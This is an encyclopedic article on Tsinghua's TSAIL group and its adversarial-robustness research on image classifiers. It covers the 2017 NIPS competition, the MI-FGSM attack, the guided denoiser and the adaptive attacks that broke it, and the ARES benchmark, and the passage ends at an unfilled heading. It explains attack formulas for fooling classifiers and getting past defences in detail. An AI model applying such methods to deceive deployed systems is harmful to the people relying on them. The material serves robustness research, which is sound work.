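# Jun Zhu's TSAIL group at Tsinghua University and its research on adversarial robustness

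## The group, adversarial examples and the 2017 competition

TSAIL is a machine learning group at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Since 2017 several of its members have studied adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that someone has altered slightly to make an AI model give a wrong output. They have built attacks that produce such inputs, defences against them and benchmarks that measure how well models resist them. They worked first on image classifiers and later on commercial models that take both images and text. Their first big result came in 2017, when they won all three tracks of a competition that Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research teams, ran at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference.

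### The people

TSAIL stands for Tsinghua Statistical Artificial Intelligence & Learning, according to the group's page, which lists six project areas, including adversarial attacks and defences, probabilistic modelling and reinforcement learning. According to Tsinghua University, co-director Jun Zhu earned a bachelor's degree there in 2005 and a doctorate in 2009, then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon. The university now lists Zhu as Bosch AI Professor in the computer science department, with adversarial robustness among several research interests. An older university staff list names Bo Zhang as the group's director.

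Two of Zhu's doctoral students, Yinpeng Dong and Tianyu Pang, did much of the robustness work. Both finished their bachelor's degrees in 2017 and their doctorates in 2022. Dong has been an assistant professor at Tsinghua's College of AI since February 2025 (Tsinghua University, *Yinpeng DONG*), and Pang has moved to Sea AI Lab. Hang Su, a former postdoctoral researcher in the group, is now an associate professor working on trustworthy machine learning (Tsinghua University, *Hang Su*). Xiaolin Hu, a member of the winning 2017 team, has worked in TSAIL since 2009 (Tsinghua University, *Xiaolin Hu*, 2021).

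Zhu co-founded the company RealAI in 2018 and is its chief scientist, according to Tsinghua University. The group's benchmark paper, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), lists RealAI as a second affiliation for both Zhu and Dong.

Dong recalled how the work began in a July 2026 interview with DeepTech, *对话清华董胤蓬* (2026) ("A conversation with Tsinghua's Yinpeng Dong"). Around the end of 2016, shortly before starting a doctorate, Dong happened to hear at a group meeting that a network with very high accuracy on photographs or faces could make serious mistakes when someone added noise too faint to see. This was startling because most people assumed that neural networks, whose connections loosely resemble the brain's, also worked in a roughly human way. The group took up the subject out of curiosity about how networks and people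 differed, and did not think of it as a safety problem at the time.

Dong also remembers adversarial examples as a direction that nobody knew about. The field was small, but papers on adversarial examples go back to 2013 and 2014. Pang counted 961 papers with "attack" in the title in the 2021 lecture slides *Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, using a running list kept by the researcher Nicholas Carlini.

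### How an attack works

A classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. An attacker may change these values only within a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed. Most of the work described here measures change by the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may change every value in the picture by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

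A non-targeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance, such as "cat" for an image of a bus.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's structure and all its parameters, including those of any defence, while in a black-box attack the attacker has no access to these. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, further divide black-box attacks by whether the attacker can send the model inputs and see its outputs.

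An attacker with no access to a model can sometimes fool it because of transferability, which means that an adversarial example made for one model often fools others. Kurakin and colleagues report that the share of examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. The attacker makes adversarial examples for a surrogate model that is open to inspection and hopes they also fool the hidden one. An ensemble attack targets several surrogates at once, on the reasoning that an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool the hidden model.

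The simplest way to make an adversarial example is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Let x be the image, y its true label and J(x, y) the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ holds one slope for every value in the image, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value went up a little. FGSM computes the gradient once and takes a single step:

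x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The attack changes every value by the full budget ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. If the loss were a straight-line function of the image near x, this would be the best possible attack. A change δ would raise the loss by the sum of δᵢ · gᵢ, where gᵢ is the slope for value i. Since no δᵢ can exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when each δᵢ equals ε times the sign of gᵢ, which raises the loss by ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. A picture of 299 by 299 pixels, a common size for classifiers of that period, has 268,203 such values. Changing almost any single value has little effect on the loss, but the attack changes all of them in the direction that raises it, and the small effects add up.

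Of course the loss is not a straight line, and over a large step the approximation breaks down. The iterative version, I-FGSM (also called the basic iterative method), takes many small steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient before each:

x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)) )

The Clip operation pulls any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the desired label t in place of y and subtracts the step, so that the loss for t falls:

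xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, t)) )

With enough steps, this procedure nearly always reaches its target on a white-box model. A later variant, which most papers call projected gradient descent (PGD), is the same except that it starts from a random point within the budget.

More steps do not make a better black-box attack, though. I-FGSM tends to overfit its perturbation to the surrogate model, so the perturbation has little effect on other models. FGSM's perturbations transfer better but are weak even against the surrogate. TSAIL's winning attack added momentum to I-FGSM to address this trade-off.

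The most popular defence at the time was adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. However, the model may learn to have gradients that are useless to the attacker instead of moving its decision boundaries, an effect called gradient masking. The attack used in training then stops working, but adversarial examples made with another model still fool the defended model. Ensemble adversarial training largely avoids this by training on adversarial examples made with several other models. The strongest baseline defence that the competition's organisers supplied was an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained this way.

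### The competition

Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio of Google Brain set up the competition because researchers had no good way to judge one another's results. Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, against attacks they choose, and a new attack may break it a month later. Robustness was hard to prove for deep networks, so the competition tested defences against attacks from independent teams who wanted to win. This was weaker evidence than a proof, but closer to real conditions than researchers' tests of their own defences. Unlike Dong, the organisers had safety in mind, and argued that similar weaknesses could one day let someone take control of far more powerful AI systems.

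The competition had separate tracks for non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs through the data science site Kaggle, and the organisers ran them on 100 cloud machines. Entrants had 1,000 images to practise on. The final round had a deadline of October 1, 2017, and used 5,000 secret images that had never been in a public dataset. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers randomly chose a limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255. Preferred Networks, whose team came fourth among the non-targeted attacks, explained in its account that an attack could change each red, green or blue value by no more than this limit. The evaluation code reduced any larger change to the limit. Each program had 500 seconds per batch.

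The final round had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. Attackers could not query the defences, so this was the hardest black-box setting. A defence earned a point for each altered image it still labelled correctly. A non-targeted attack earned a point each time a defence mislabelled its image, and a targeted attack earned one each time a defence chose the assigned label. The final score was the share of possible points earned, a plain average over opponents and images. A program that crashed or ran out of time on any image did not count towards its opponents' scores. Judging by the raw totals, 145 of the 156 attacks and 105 of the 107 defences counted.

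TSAIL came first in each track.

| Track | TSAIL | Second place | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 0.953 | 0.924 | 0.773 |
| Non-targeted attack | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.346 |
| Targeted attack | 0.402 | 0.369 | 0.200 |

The conference programme, *Competition I* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2017), lists Dong, Pang and Fangzhou Liao as the winners for both attack and defence. The full team also included Zhu, Hu and Ming Liang. Their defence was a denoiser, a network meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier.

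TSAIL beat the baselines by large margins, but its margins over the runners-up varied considerably. In the non-targeted track it beat Sangxia Huang, who entered alone, by half a percentage point. The second-placed defence, from a team called iyswim, added random resizing and padding in front of the organisers' baseline network without retraining it, raising its score from 0.773 to 0.924. Every team scored low in the targeted track. The third-placed team in that track found that a targeted attack built on a single model often lowered another model's accuracy but almost never produced the intended label.

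### What the average left out

The competition ranked defences by their mean accuracy over all attacks, where accuracy is the share of the 5,000 images that a defence labelled correctly after an attack had altered them. After the competition, the organisers also computed each defence's worst-case score, which is its lowest accuracy against any single attack.

| Defence | Rank | Average | Worst case |
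|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 0.953 | 0.118 |
| iyswim | 2 | 0.924 | 0.252 |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 0.915 | 0.267 |
| erko | 4 | 0.912 | 0.292 |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 0.911 | 0.068 |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 0.872 | 0.536 |
| Best baseline | 56 | 0.773 | 0.019 |

TSAIL's defence classified 592 of 5,000 images correctly against the attack that worked best on it. Rafael Moraes's defence, which placed 24th, had the best worst-case score of all the entries, with at least 2,679 images correct against every attack.

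Both things can be true because the score is an average over 145 attacks, so each attack carries less than 0.7% of it. A defence that was perfect against 144 of them and got every image wrong against the last would still have scored 0.993. Leaving out the hardest attack would have raised TSAIL's average only from 0.953 to 0.959, although that attack caused 4,408 of the defence's 33,956 errors, or 13%. Moraes's defence made nearly three times as many errors, but they were spread more evenly across the attacks, and its hardest attack caused only 2.5% of them. The defences' average also included targeted attacks, which Kurakin and colleagues describe as much weaker than the non-targeted ones, so a good part of the score came from resisting attacks that posed little danger.

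The minimum is more relevant to security because a real attacker does not pick a method at random from 145 options. Anyone who found the attack that held TSAIL's defence to 12% would keep using it. The organisers more cautiously drew a similar conclusion, that a model may achieve high average accuracy and still be vulnerable to an adversary who can find the right examples.

The same gap appears among the attacks. TSAIL's non-targeted attack fooled the defence most resistant to it on only 13.6% of images. Huang's attack averaged half a point less overall, but its lowest rate against any defence was 34.1%. Every targeted attack in the competition scored zero against at least one defence.

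Even the worst-case scores probably overstate the defences' robustness, because they cover only the attacks entered in the competition, and the attackers had not seen the defences. The exception was the baseline, whose network was public. Both Huang's attack and TSAIL's targeted attack used that network as one of their surrogates, which made the baseline almost a white-box target and may well be why its accuracy fell as low as 1.9%.

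## The attack and the defence that won

TSAIL wrote up both winning methods before the end of 2017. A few months later, two outside groups reduced the defence's accuracy to zero, but other researchers still build on the attack.

### Momentum

The attack is the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, or MI-FGSM. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) use two terms from model training to describe the trade-off that momentum was meant to ease. FGSM underfits the surrogate model, the network whose gradient it uses, because its single step is too large for the linear approximation to hold. In their tests, FGSM fooled its surrogate, Inception v3, on only 72.3% of images, and this rate fell when they allowed large perturbations.

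I-FGSM overfits the surrogate instead. Different classifiers draw similar but not identical boundaries between classes, and near any photograph there may be small regions where one network misclassifies images that the others get right. An attack that follows the surrogate's gradient closely can easily end up in such a region. I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 every time, but its success on other networks gradually fell as Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from one to ten.

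Momentum is a technique from the 1960s that speeds up optimisation by keeping a running total of past gradients and moving along the total. MI-FGSM starts with g₀ = 0 and repeats two operations T times:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁),  with α = ε/T

The L1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm makes them all the same size. Raw gradients vary a lot in scale from step to step, and a single large one could otherwise dominate the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over to the next step. With μ = 0 the method is plain I-FGSM, and with μ = 1 it adds up all the gradients so far. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and got the best transfer at around 1. Since T steps of size ε/T cannot add up to more than ε, the attack stays within its budget without clipping.

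If an image has only two pixel values, μ = 1, α = 1.6 and the first normalised gradient is (0.6, 0.4), I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both change the image by (1.6, 1.6), because both signs are positive. They then compute the same second gradient, say (0.7, −0.3). I-FGSM uses only this gradient, so it raises the first value and lowers the second, which brings the total change to (3.2, 0). MI-FGSM adds the two gradients and gets (1.3, 0.1). Both signs are still positive, so the total change is (3.2, 3.2). Momentum thus overrides a brief reversal, but if a third gradient again had −0.3 for the second pixel, the running total there would drop to −0.2 and MI-FGSM would lower that value too.

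Dong and colleagues ran their main test on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection sorted into 1,000 classes. All seven networks in the study classified these photographs correctly before the attack. The perturbation budget was 16 on the 0–255 scale, and the iterative attacks took ten steps. The table gives the attack success rate, here the share of images mislabelled, for examples made on Inception v3.

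| Network attacked | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the surrogate) | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Adding momentum to I-FGSM more than doubled its success rate on the three normally trained networks without reducing it on the surrogate model, but helped little against the adversarially trained network.

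Dong and colleagues also found that successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it. They suggest that steadier steps might help either by carrying the image past the small pockets peculiar to the surrogate or by adding up to a bigger change. In the example above, I-FGSM's second step undid its first on one of the pixels. The size of the change can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM moves every value by the full ε, at least as far as MI-FGSM does, and still transferred much less well.

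### Several surrogates at once

TSAIL combined momentum with an ensemble attack, which raises the question of how to merge several networks into one target. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. TSAIL took a weighted average of the logits of K networks,

l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + w₂l₂(x) + … + w_K l_K(x),

with weights that add up to 1, and computed a single loss from the result. MI-FGSM then runs as if the K networks were one.

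An attacker could also average the networks' probabilities, or compute each network's loss separately and average the losses. Dong and colleagues prefer to average logits because they preserve fine differences between the networks' outputs. With two classes, for example, a logit lead of 5 means a probability of 99.3% and a lead of 10 means 99.995%. The probabilities are almost the same, but in the second case the attacker must overcome twice as large a lead to change the network's answer.

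To measure transfer, they attacked three of four ordinary networks together and tested the resulting images on the fourth. With Inception v3 held out, fusing logits fooled it on 87.9% of images, compared with 83.3% for averaging probabilities and 81.9% for averaging losses. Fusing logits also worked best when each of the other networks was held out, with success rates from 69.6% to 81.2%.

Momentum and the ensemble contributed about equally to the 87.9%. I-FGSM with its best single surrogate fooled Inception v3 on 37.8% of images. Adding momentum with the same surrogate raised this to 69.8%, and using three surrogates without momentum raised it to 72.1%.

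The adversarially trained networks were harder to fool. Dong and colleagues used six surrogates and 20 steps, and their highest success rate was 40.3%, on a version of Inception v3. The rates on the other two held-out networks were 37.6% and 23.3%. In each case the surrogates included two networks trained by the same defensive method as the target, and an attacker without such surrogates would probably have done worse. The results still showed that ensemble adversarial training, the strongest defence then available for ImageNet, was vulnerable to black-box attacks.

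In the competition's non-targeted track, TSAIL attacked eight networks at once, four of them adversarially trained. In the targeted track, it concentrated on a few public networks in common use because, as the team reported in the account by Kurakin and colleagues, it had seen no transfer in targeted attacks. Sharma, Le and Alzantot, who won both attack tracks of a follow-up competition, also found poor transfer in *CAAD 2018* (2018). They ran TSAIL's targeted attack with a budget of 32 for 1,000 steps, compared with the roughly 20 that the 2017 time limit had allowed. The attack produced the chosen label on 96.4% of images for an adversarially trained network that it used as a surrogate, on 0.5% for an ordinary network that it did not, and on none for TSAIL's own defence. TSAIL's winning score in the targeted track therefore came largely from guessing which public networks the defenders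 would use.

### Transfer as generalisation

Dong and colleagues end by comparing the process of making an adversarial example to training a model. The surrogates are like the training data, and fooling an unseen network is like doing well on unseen data. Momentum and more training data both help models generalise, so it makes sense that momentum and more surrogates help examples transfer. The researchers expected other training tricks to help too.

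Later results support this. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. For most of the comparisons, Wang and colleagues made examples on one ResNet-50 network with a budget of 16 and ten steps, then tested them on 13 targets, including the same ResNet-50 and five defences. The average success rate was 27.7% for I-FGSM, 30.3% for FGSM and 38.3% for MI-FGSM. Randomly resizing and padding the image before each gradient, much as people vary training images to help a model generalise, raised MI-FGSM to 49.6%. MEF, an attack that searches for regions where the loss is also high at neighbouring points, reached 77.5%. MI-FGSM is now well behind the best methods, but Wang and colleagues still use it as the default base for most of the others.

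### The guided denoiser

TSAIL's defence placed a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) first tried a denoising autoencoder, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The compression lost fine detail, and Inception v3's accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 76.7% to 58.3%.

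They then switched to a U-net. This design has extra connections that carry detail from each layer in the shrinking half of the network straight across to the layer of the same resolution in the rebuilding half. Their U-net estimates only the perturbation, dx̂, instead of redrawing the whole picture. Subtracting the estimate from the altered image x* gives the denoised image:

x̂ = x* − dx̂

Accuracy on unaltered photographs was now 75.3%, close to the undefended figure.

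At first Liao and colleagues trained the U-net to bring x̂ as close as possible to the clean image x, pixel by pixel. This failed on their "white-box" test set, which they made using the classifier's own gradients. At ε = 4 the defended classifier got 20.0% of these images right, barely better than the 14.5% it got with no defence. At ε = 16 the denoiser removed more than 60% of the pixel error, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The discarded autoencoder left more than twice as much pixel error as the U-net at ε = 4, yet accuracy with it was 51.4%. Evidently, the classifier could still treat a denoised image differently from the clean one when their pixels were close.

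To find out why, Liao and colleagues ran 30 altered images through the classifier and measured how far its internal values at each layer were from those for the clean images. The denoised images started out close to the clean ones, but the small remaining error grew from layer to layer, and by the top it was nearly as large as for images with no denoising. They call this the error amplification effect. Random noise did not grow in this way.

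They therefore compared the images inside the classifier instead of at the pixels. If f_l(x) stands for the values that layer l produces for image x, the new loss is

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

During training, the classifier processes the clean image and the denoised version of the altered image. The loss is the difference between the classifier's activations for the two images at layer l, and training adjusts only the denoiser to reduce it. The method needs no labels. In one version l is the last convolutional layer, and in another it is the layer that outputs the logits.

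The training set contained 210,000 altered images, made by applying seven attacks to 30,000 photographs. Ensemble adversarial training used all 1.2 million ImageNet training photographs. The table compares the accuracy of Inception v3 under each defence. The "black-box" examples came from Inception v4, which was not used to train the denoiser.

| Defence | Unaltered | "White-box", ε = 4 | "White-box", ε = 16 | Black-box, ε = 4 | Black-box, ε = 16 |
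|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Denoiser guided by logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

With the guided denoiser, perturbations of size 4 reduced the classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 also protected a ResNet almost as well as one trained for the ResNet, and the method worked on 250 object classes that Liao and colleagues had left out of training.

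Despite its name, the guided denoiser leaves an image further from the clean photograph, pixel for pixel, than the adversarial example was. Liao and colleagues found that some of its changes cancel the attacker's perturbation, often overshooting, while others add a pattern that makes the image easier to classify. They describe the denoiser as an "anti-adversarial transformer". For the competition, they trained a separate denoiser for each of four classifiers, using 14 kinds of attack, and averaged the classifiers' logits.

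### Attacking the denoiser as well

In the "white-box" tests, the attacker used gradients from the classifier and ignored the denoiser in front of it. Liao and colleagues concede in a footnote that these "should be called oblivious attacks", a term Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had introduced for attacks that ignore the defence. The denoiser had also been trained on images altered by the same two attack methods, though the photographs were different.

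A real white-box attacker would know about the denoiser and could get past it with existing techniques. The denoiser is a neural network, so it and the classifier form one longer network, and the attacker can compute gradients through all of it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (February 2018). Their copy of the defended model kept 75% accuracy at ε = 2 when the attack used only the classifier. When they ran PGD on the two networks together, it found adversarial examples that the weaker attack had missed, and accuracy fell to 0%. They call the gap between a model's measured robustness and its true robustness "obscurity", and here it was 75 points.

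Two months later, in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini attacked the code and trained model that TSAIL had released. They applied standard PGD end to end and reduced accuracy to 0% with changes of at most 4/255, the smallest budget in the competition. A targeted version of the attack produced the chosen label every time.

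Nobody disputes these numbers, but they matter less if white-box attacks are rare. Liao and colleagues had argued that attackers seldom have full access to a working system, which makes defences against black-box attacks "more desirable". Athalye and Carlini answer that it is still not useful to resist oblivious attacks, in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence, because any serious attacker would consider that there might be one and try to get round it. Even a black-box attacker may know that the target uses a denoiser and lack only its parameters. Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious setting only to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak attacker, and many earlier defences had already passed that test. Athalye and Carlini add that, in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too.

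Athalye and Carlini are right about the "white-box" columns, which assume an attacker who has the classifier's parameters but ignores the network in front of it, something an attacker would have no reason to do. Their point about black-box attacks was weaker at the time, because they ran no black-box test. Uesato and colleagues credited the denoiser with real progress against black-box attackers, and Kurakin and colleagues thought the competition had shown that denoising could work in that setting. However, one competition entry had already reduced the defence's accuracy to 12% without any access to it.

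### Better black-box attacks

Sharma and colleagues tested the denoiser again in late 2018. The non-targeted momentum attack fooled it on 69.9% of images, and a network trained in advance to generate perturbations fooled it on all of them. However, these tests favoured the attacker, because the budget was 32, twice the 2017 maximum, and the surrogates included two of the four classifiers inside the defence.

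TSAIL produced the clearest black-box result. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) noticed that defended classifiers rely on different parts of a picture from ordinary ones, so a perturbation tuned to the regions an ordinary surrogate model uses may fail against them. They designed an attack that optimises one perturbation over 225 copies of the image, each shifted by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, but image classifiers respond almost identically to slightly shifted images, so blurring a single gradient gives nearly the same result as averaging all 225.

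The group made the examples on four ordinary, undefended networks and kept perturbations within the competition's maximum of 16. Plain MI-FGSM fooled the denoiser on 38.6% of images. Adding random resizing and padding raised this to 57.7%, and also blurring the gradient raised it to 82.6%. The full attack had an average success rate of 82% against eight defences, including the competition's top three, and the group concluded that such defences were "far from real security".

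Attackers can now fool the denoiser using just one ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. In the tests by Wang and colleagues with that surrogate, MI-FGSM succeeded on only 17.9% of images, while the strongest attack, OPS, succeeded on 98.1%. OPS applies random transformations and random noise to the image as it computes gradients.

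## Defences retested and the ARES benchmark, 2018 to 2023

After the 2017 competition, Tianyu Pang led work on several more defences at TSAIL. Outside researchers and TSAIL retested them and found that they gave far less protection than the first results had suggested. Adversarial training held up better, and Pang's next papers built on it.

### Networks that disagree about the wrong answers

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. Networks trained separately on the same data tend to learn similar features, so an adversarial example made for one often fools the rest. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to make the networks less alike. They trained the networks to all predict the correct label but differ in their predictions for the other labels. Training them to make mistakes on different images would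 have lowered accuracy too much, because each network already gets most images right.

For each training image, they take one network's probabilities, delete the entry for the true label and scale the remaining entries to a vector of length 1. These vectors, one per network, form the columns of a matrix M. The ensemble's diversity is

D = det(MᵀM),

the squared volume that the vectors span. For two networks this is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. D is 0 if both networks spread their leftover probability over the wrong classes in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no wrong class in common.

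The method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), trains all the networks together to minimise

Σₖ CEₖ − α · H(F) − β · log D

Here CEₖ is the ordinary classification loss of network k, F is the ensemble's average prediction, and H is the entropy of F, which grows as the probability spreads over more classes. Without the entropy term, the best solution would give the true label a probability of 1, so the networks could not differ in the probabilities they give the wrong classes. With three networks and ten classes, the ideal solution divides the nine wrong classes into three groups and assigns one group to each network. The method is called "adaptive" because this division can differ between images. A network might give "dog" a probability of 0.7 for two photographs of dogs, but spread the rest over car, frog and ship for one and plane, truck and cat for the other.

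The main tests used CIFAR-10, a public set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ADP ensemble of three small ResNets mislabelled 6.56% of unaltered images, compared with 6.78% for an ensemble of three networks trained separately. Under PGD with ε = 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 out of 255), the ADP ensemble was 48.4% accurate and the ordinary ensemble 23.4%. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, where the accuracies at the same ε were 18.3% and 11.7%. Pang and colleagues suggest that with so many classes the wrong-label probabilities become too small for training to shape easily.

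### Attacks designed for each defence

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, retested thirteen defences from recent machine learning conferences and got round all of them. Pang was the first author on three of these defences: ADP, the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss and Mixup Inference. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated a clear idea, so being selected did not mean that a defence looked weak. They expected MMC to be a strong candidate because it improved on an earlier defence.

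The original tests of ADP stopped too early. Pang and colleagues had run PGD for ten steps of ε/10, which leaves the attack little room to correct a step in the wrong direction. Their results also contained a warning sign, because at ε = 0.02 the ADP ensemble appeared more robust than an adversarially trained model, which Tramèr and colleagues thought unlikely. They compared the ensemble's 30.4% accuracy under PGD with the adversarially trained model's 27.8% under BIM (the basic iterative method, or I-FGSM), but the ensemble was also ahead under BIM alone, with 31.0%. Tramèr and colleagues then strengthened the attack in stages, keeping ε at 0.01.

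| Attack on ADP | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD as in the original tests | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the images that remained | 5% |
| Several more attempts with that attack | 0% |

A different attack starts from a heavily distorted image that the model already gets wrong, then moves towards the original photograph along the boundary between right and wrong answers.

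MMC changes the loss used in training. Each class has a fixed point μ, and the network learns to map an image x to a feature vector g(x) near the point for its class. To classify a new image, the model picks the nearest point. The original tests treated the negative distances as logits and attacked the usual cross-entropy loss. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit tended to be near 0 and the others near −200. With a gap that wide, the loss on a correctly classified image is around e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so the attack has no slope to follow. They attacked the distances directly, moving the image so as to minimise

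‖g(x) − μᵢ‖²

for each wrong class i in turn. At ε = 0.031, about 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5%. The cross-entropy attack had left 24%.

Mixup Inference defends an already trained model by blending the input with randomly chosen images, 60% input to 40% other image, and averaging the logits over 15 such blends. This shrinks any perturbation to 60% of its size. Without the defence, the strongest model in the original paper had 42.5% accuracy under attack at 8/255. With it, accuracy was about 57% against an attack intended to be adaptive. That attack generated several adversarial examples separately, each of which failed, and averaged them. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in every gradient step, and accuracy dropped to 43.9%. The defence had therefore added at most 1.4 points, and the rest of the model's robustness came from adversarial training.

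Most of the thirteen papers had already reported some form of adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues built stronger ones using existing techniques. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. They found the evidence for the ideas behind the defences inadequate, but did not dismiss the ideas as worthless.

### Two curves instead of one number

TSAIL had already found ADP inadequate in its own tests. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran 15 attacks against eight CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models, including one undefended model in each set. The 15 attacks used 12 methods, three of which were run as both white-box and transfer attacks. The group presented the work in 2020 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and the benchmark's software became known as ARES (Adversarial Robustness Evaluation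 for Safety).

The benchmark covers white-box attacks and three kinds of black-box attack. Transfer-based attackers have only the training data, which they use to build a surrogate model. Score-based attackers can send the model images and read its output probabilities, while decision-based attackers see only the predicted label.

Most researchers at the time reported accuracy at a single perturbation budget. Dong and colleagues replaced this with two curves:

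- **Accuracy against perturbation budget.** The number of attack steps stays fixed while ε varies. For each image, a binary search finds the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. Accuracy at any ε is then the share of images that need more than ε.
- **Accuracy against attack strength.** The budget stays fixed while the number of steps or queries varies. A model that falls to zero after 100 steps resists the attack better than one that falls after ten, though both end at zero.

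The second curve would have exposed the problem with ADP's original tests, where accuracy was still dropping well after ten steps.

The group argued for the first curve by comparing two forms of adversarial training. PGD adversarial training (PGD-AT) trains on examples made with PGD. TRADES also trains on altered images, but penalises the model for changing its prediction between the original and the altered version. Against white-box attacks, TRADES was more accurate at ε = 0.05 and PGD-AT at ε = 0.15, so a researcher could make either look better by choosing the budget. However, 0.15 is about 38/255, nearly five times the 8/255 for which both models were trained. In 2023 the group found a more convincing case at 4/255 and 8/255, both commonly used budgets. At 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained for that budget had 46.7% accuracy, while one trained for 16/255 had 41.0%. At 8/255, the model trained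 for 16/255 was more accurate.

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. NAttack is a score-based attack that searches for a good distribution of perturbations using up to 20,000 queries.

| Model | Unaltered | White-box BIM | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% |
| PGD-AT | 87.3% | 48.3% | 48.6% |
| Convex (certified training) | 66.3% | 34.3% | 33.1% |
| RSE (random noise in the model) | 86.1% | 23.5% | 48.6% |
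| ADP | 94.1% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepDefense | 79.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No defence | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two adversarially trained models ranked highest, and the best model on ImageNet was also adversarially trained. ADP had the highest accuracy on unaltered images but did poorly under attack. NAttack lowered its accuracy more than BIM did, even though only BIM uses the model's gradients. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so BIM had evidently not found the worst examples for ADP, and even the 12.2% figure overstated its robustness.

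The group's best-known attack adds momentum to BIM, but this did not improve transfer on CIFAR-10. The undefended network kept 70.3% accuracy against BIM examples made on TRADES and 71.5% against the momentum version. Momentum did help on ImageNet. Dong and colleagues suspect that the larger images give BIM more room to overfit the surrogate, the problem momentum was designed to fix.

The benchmark did not include the guided denoiser, although Dong and colleagues chose defences with public code and trained models, and the denoiser had both. They included random resizing and padding, which had come second to the denoiser in 2017, along with several others that researchers had already broken.

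### RobustBench and the state of the leaderboard

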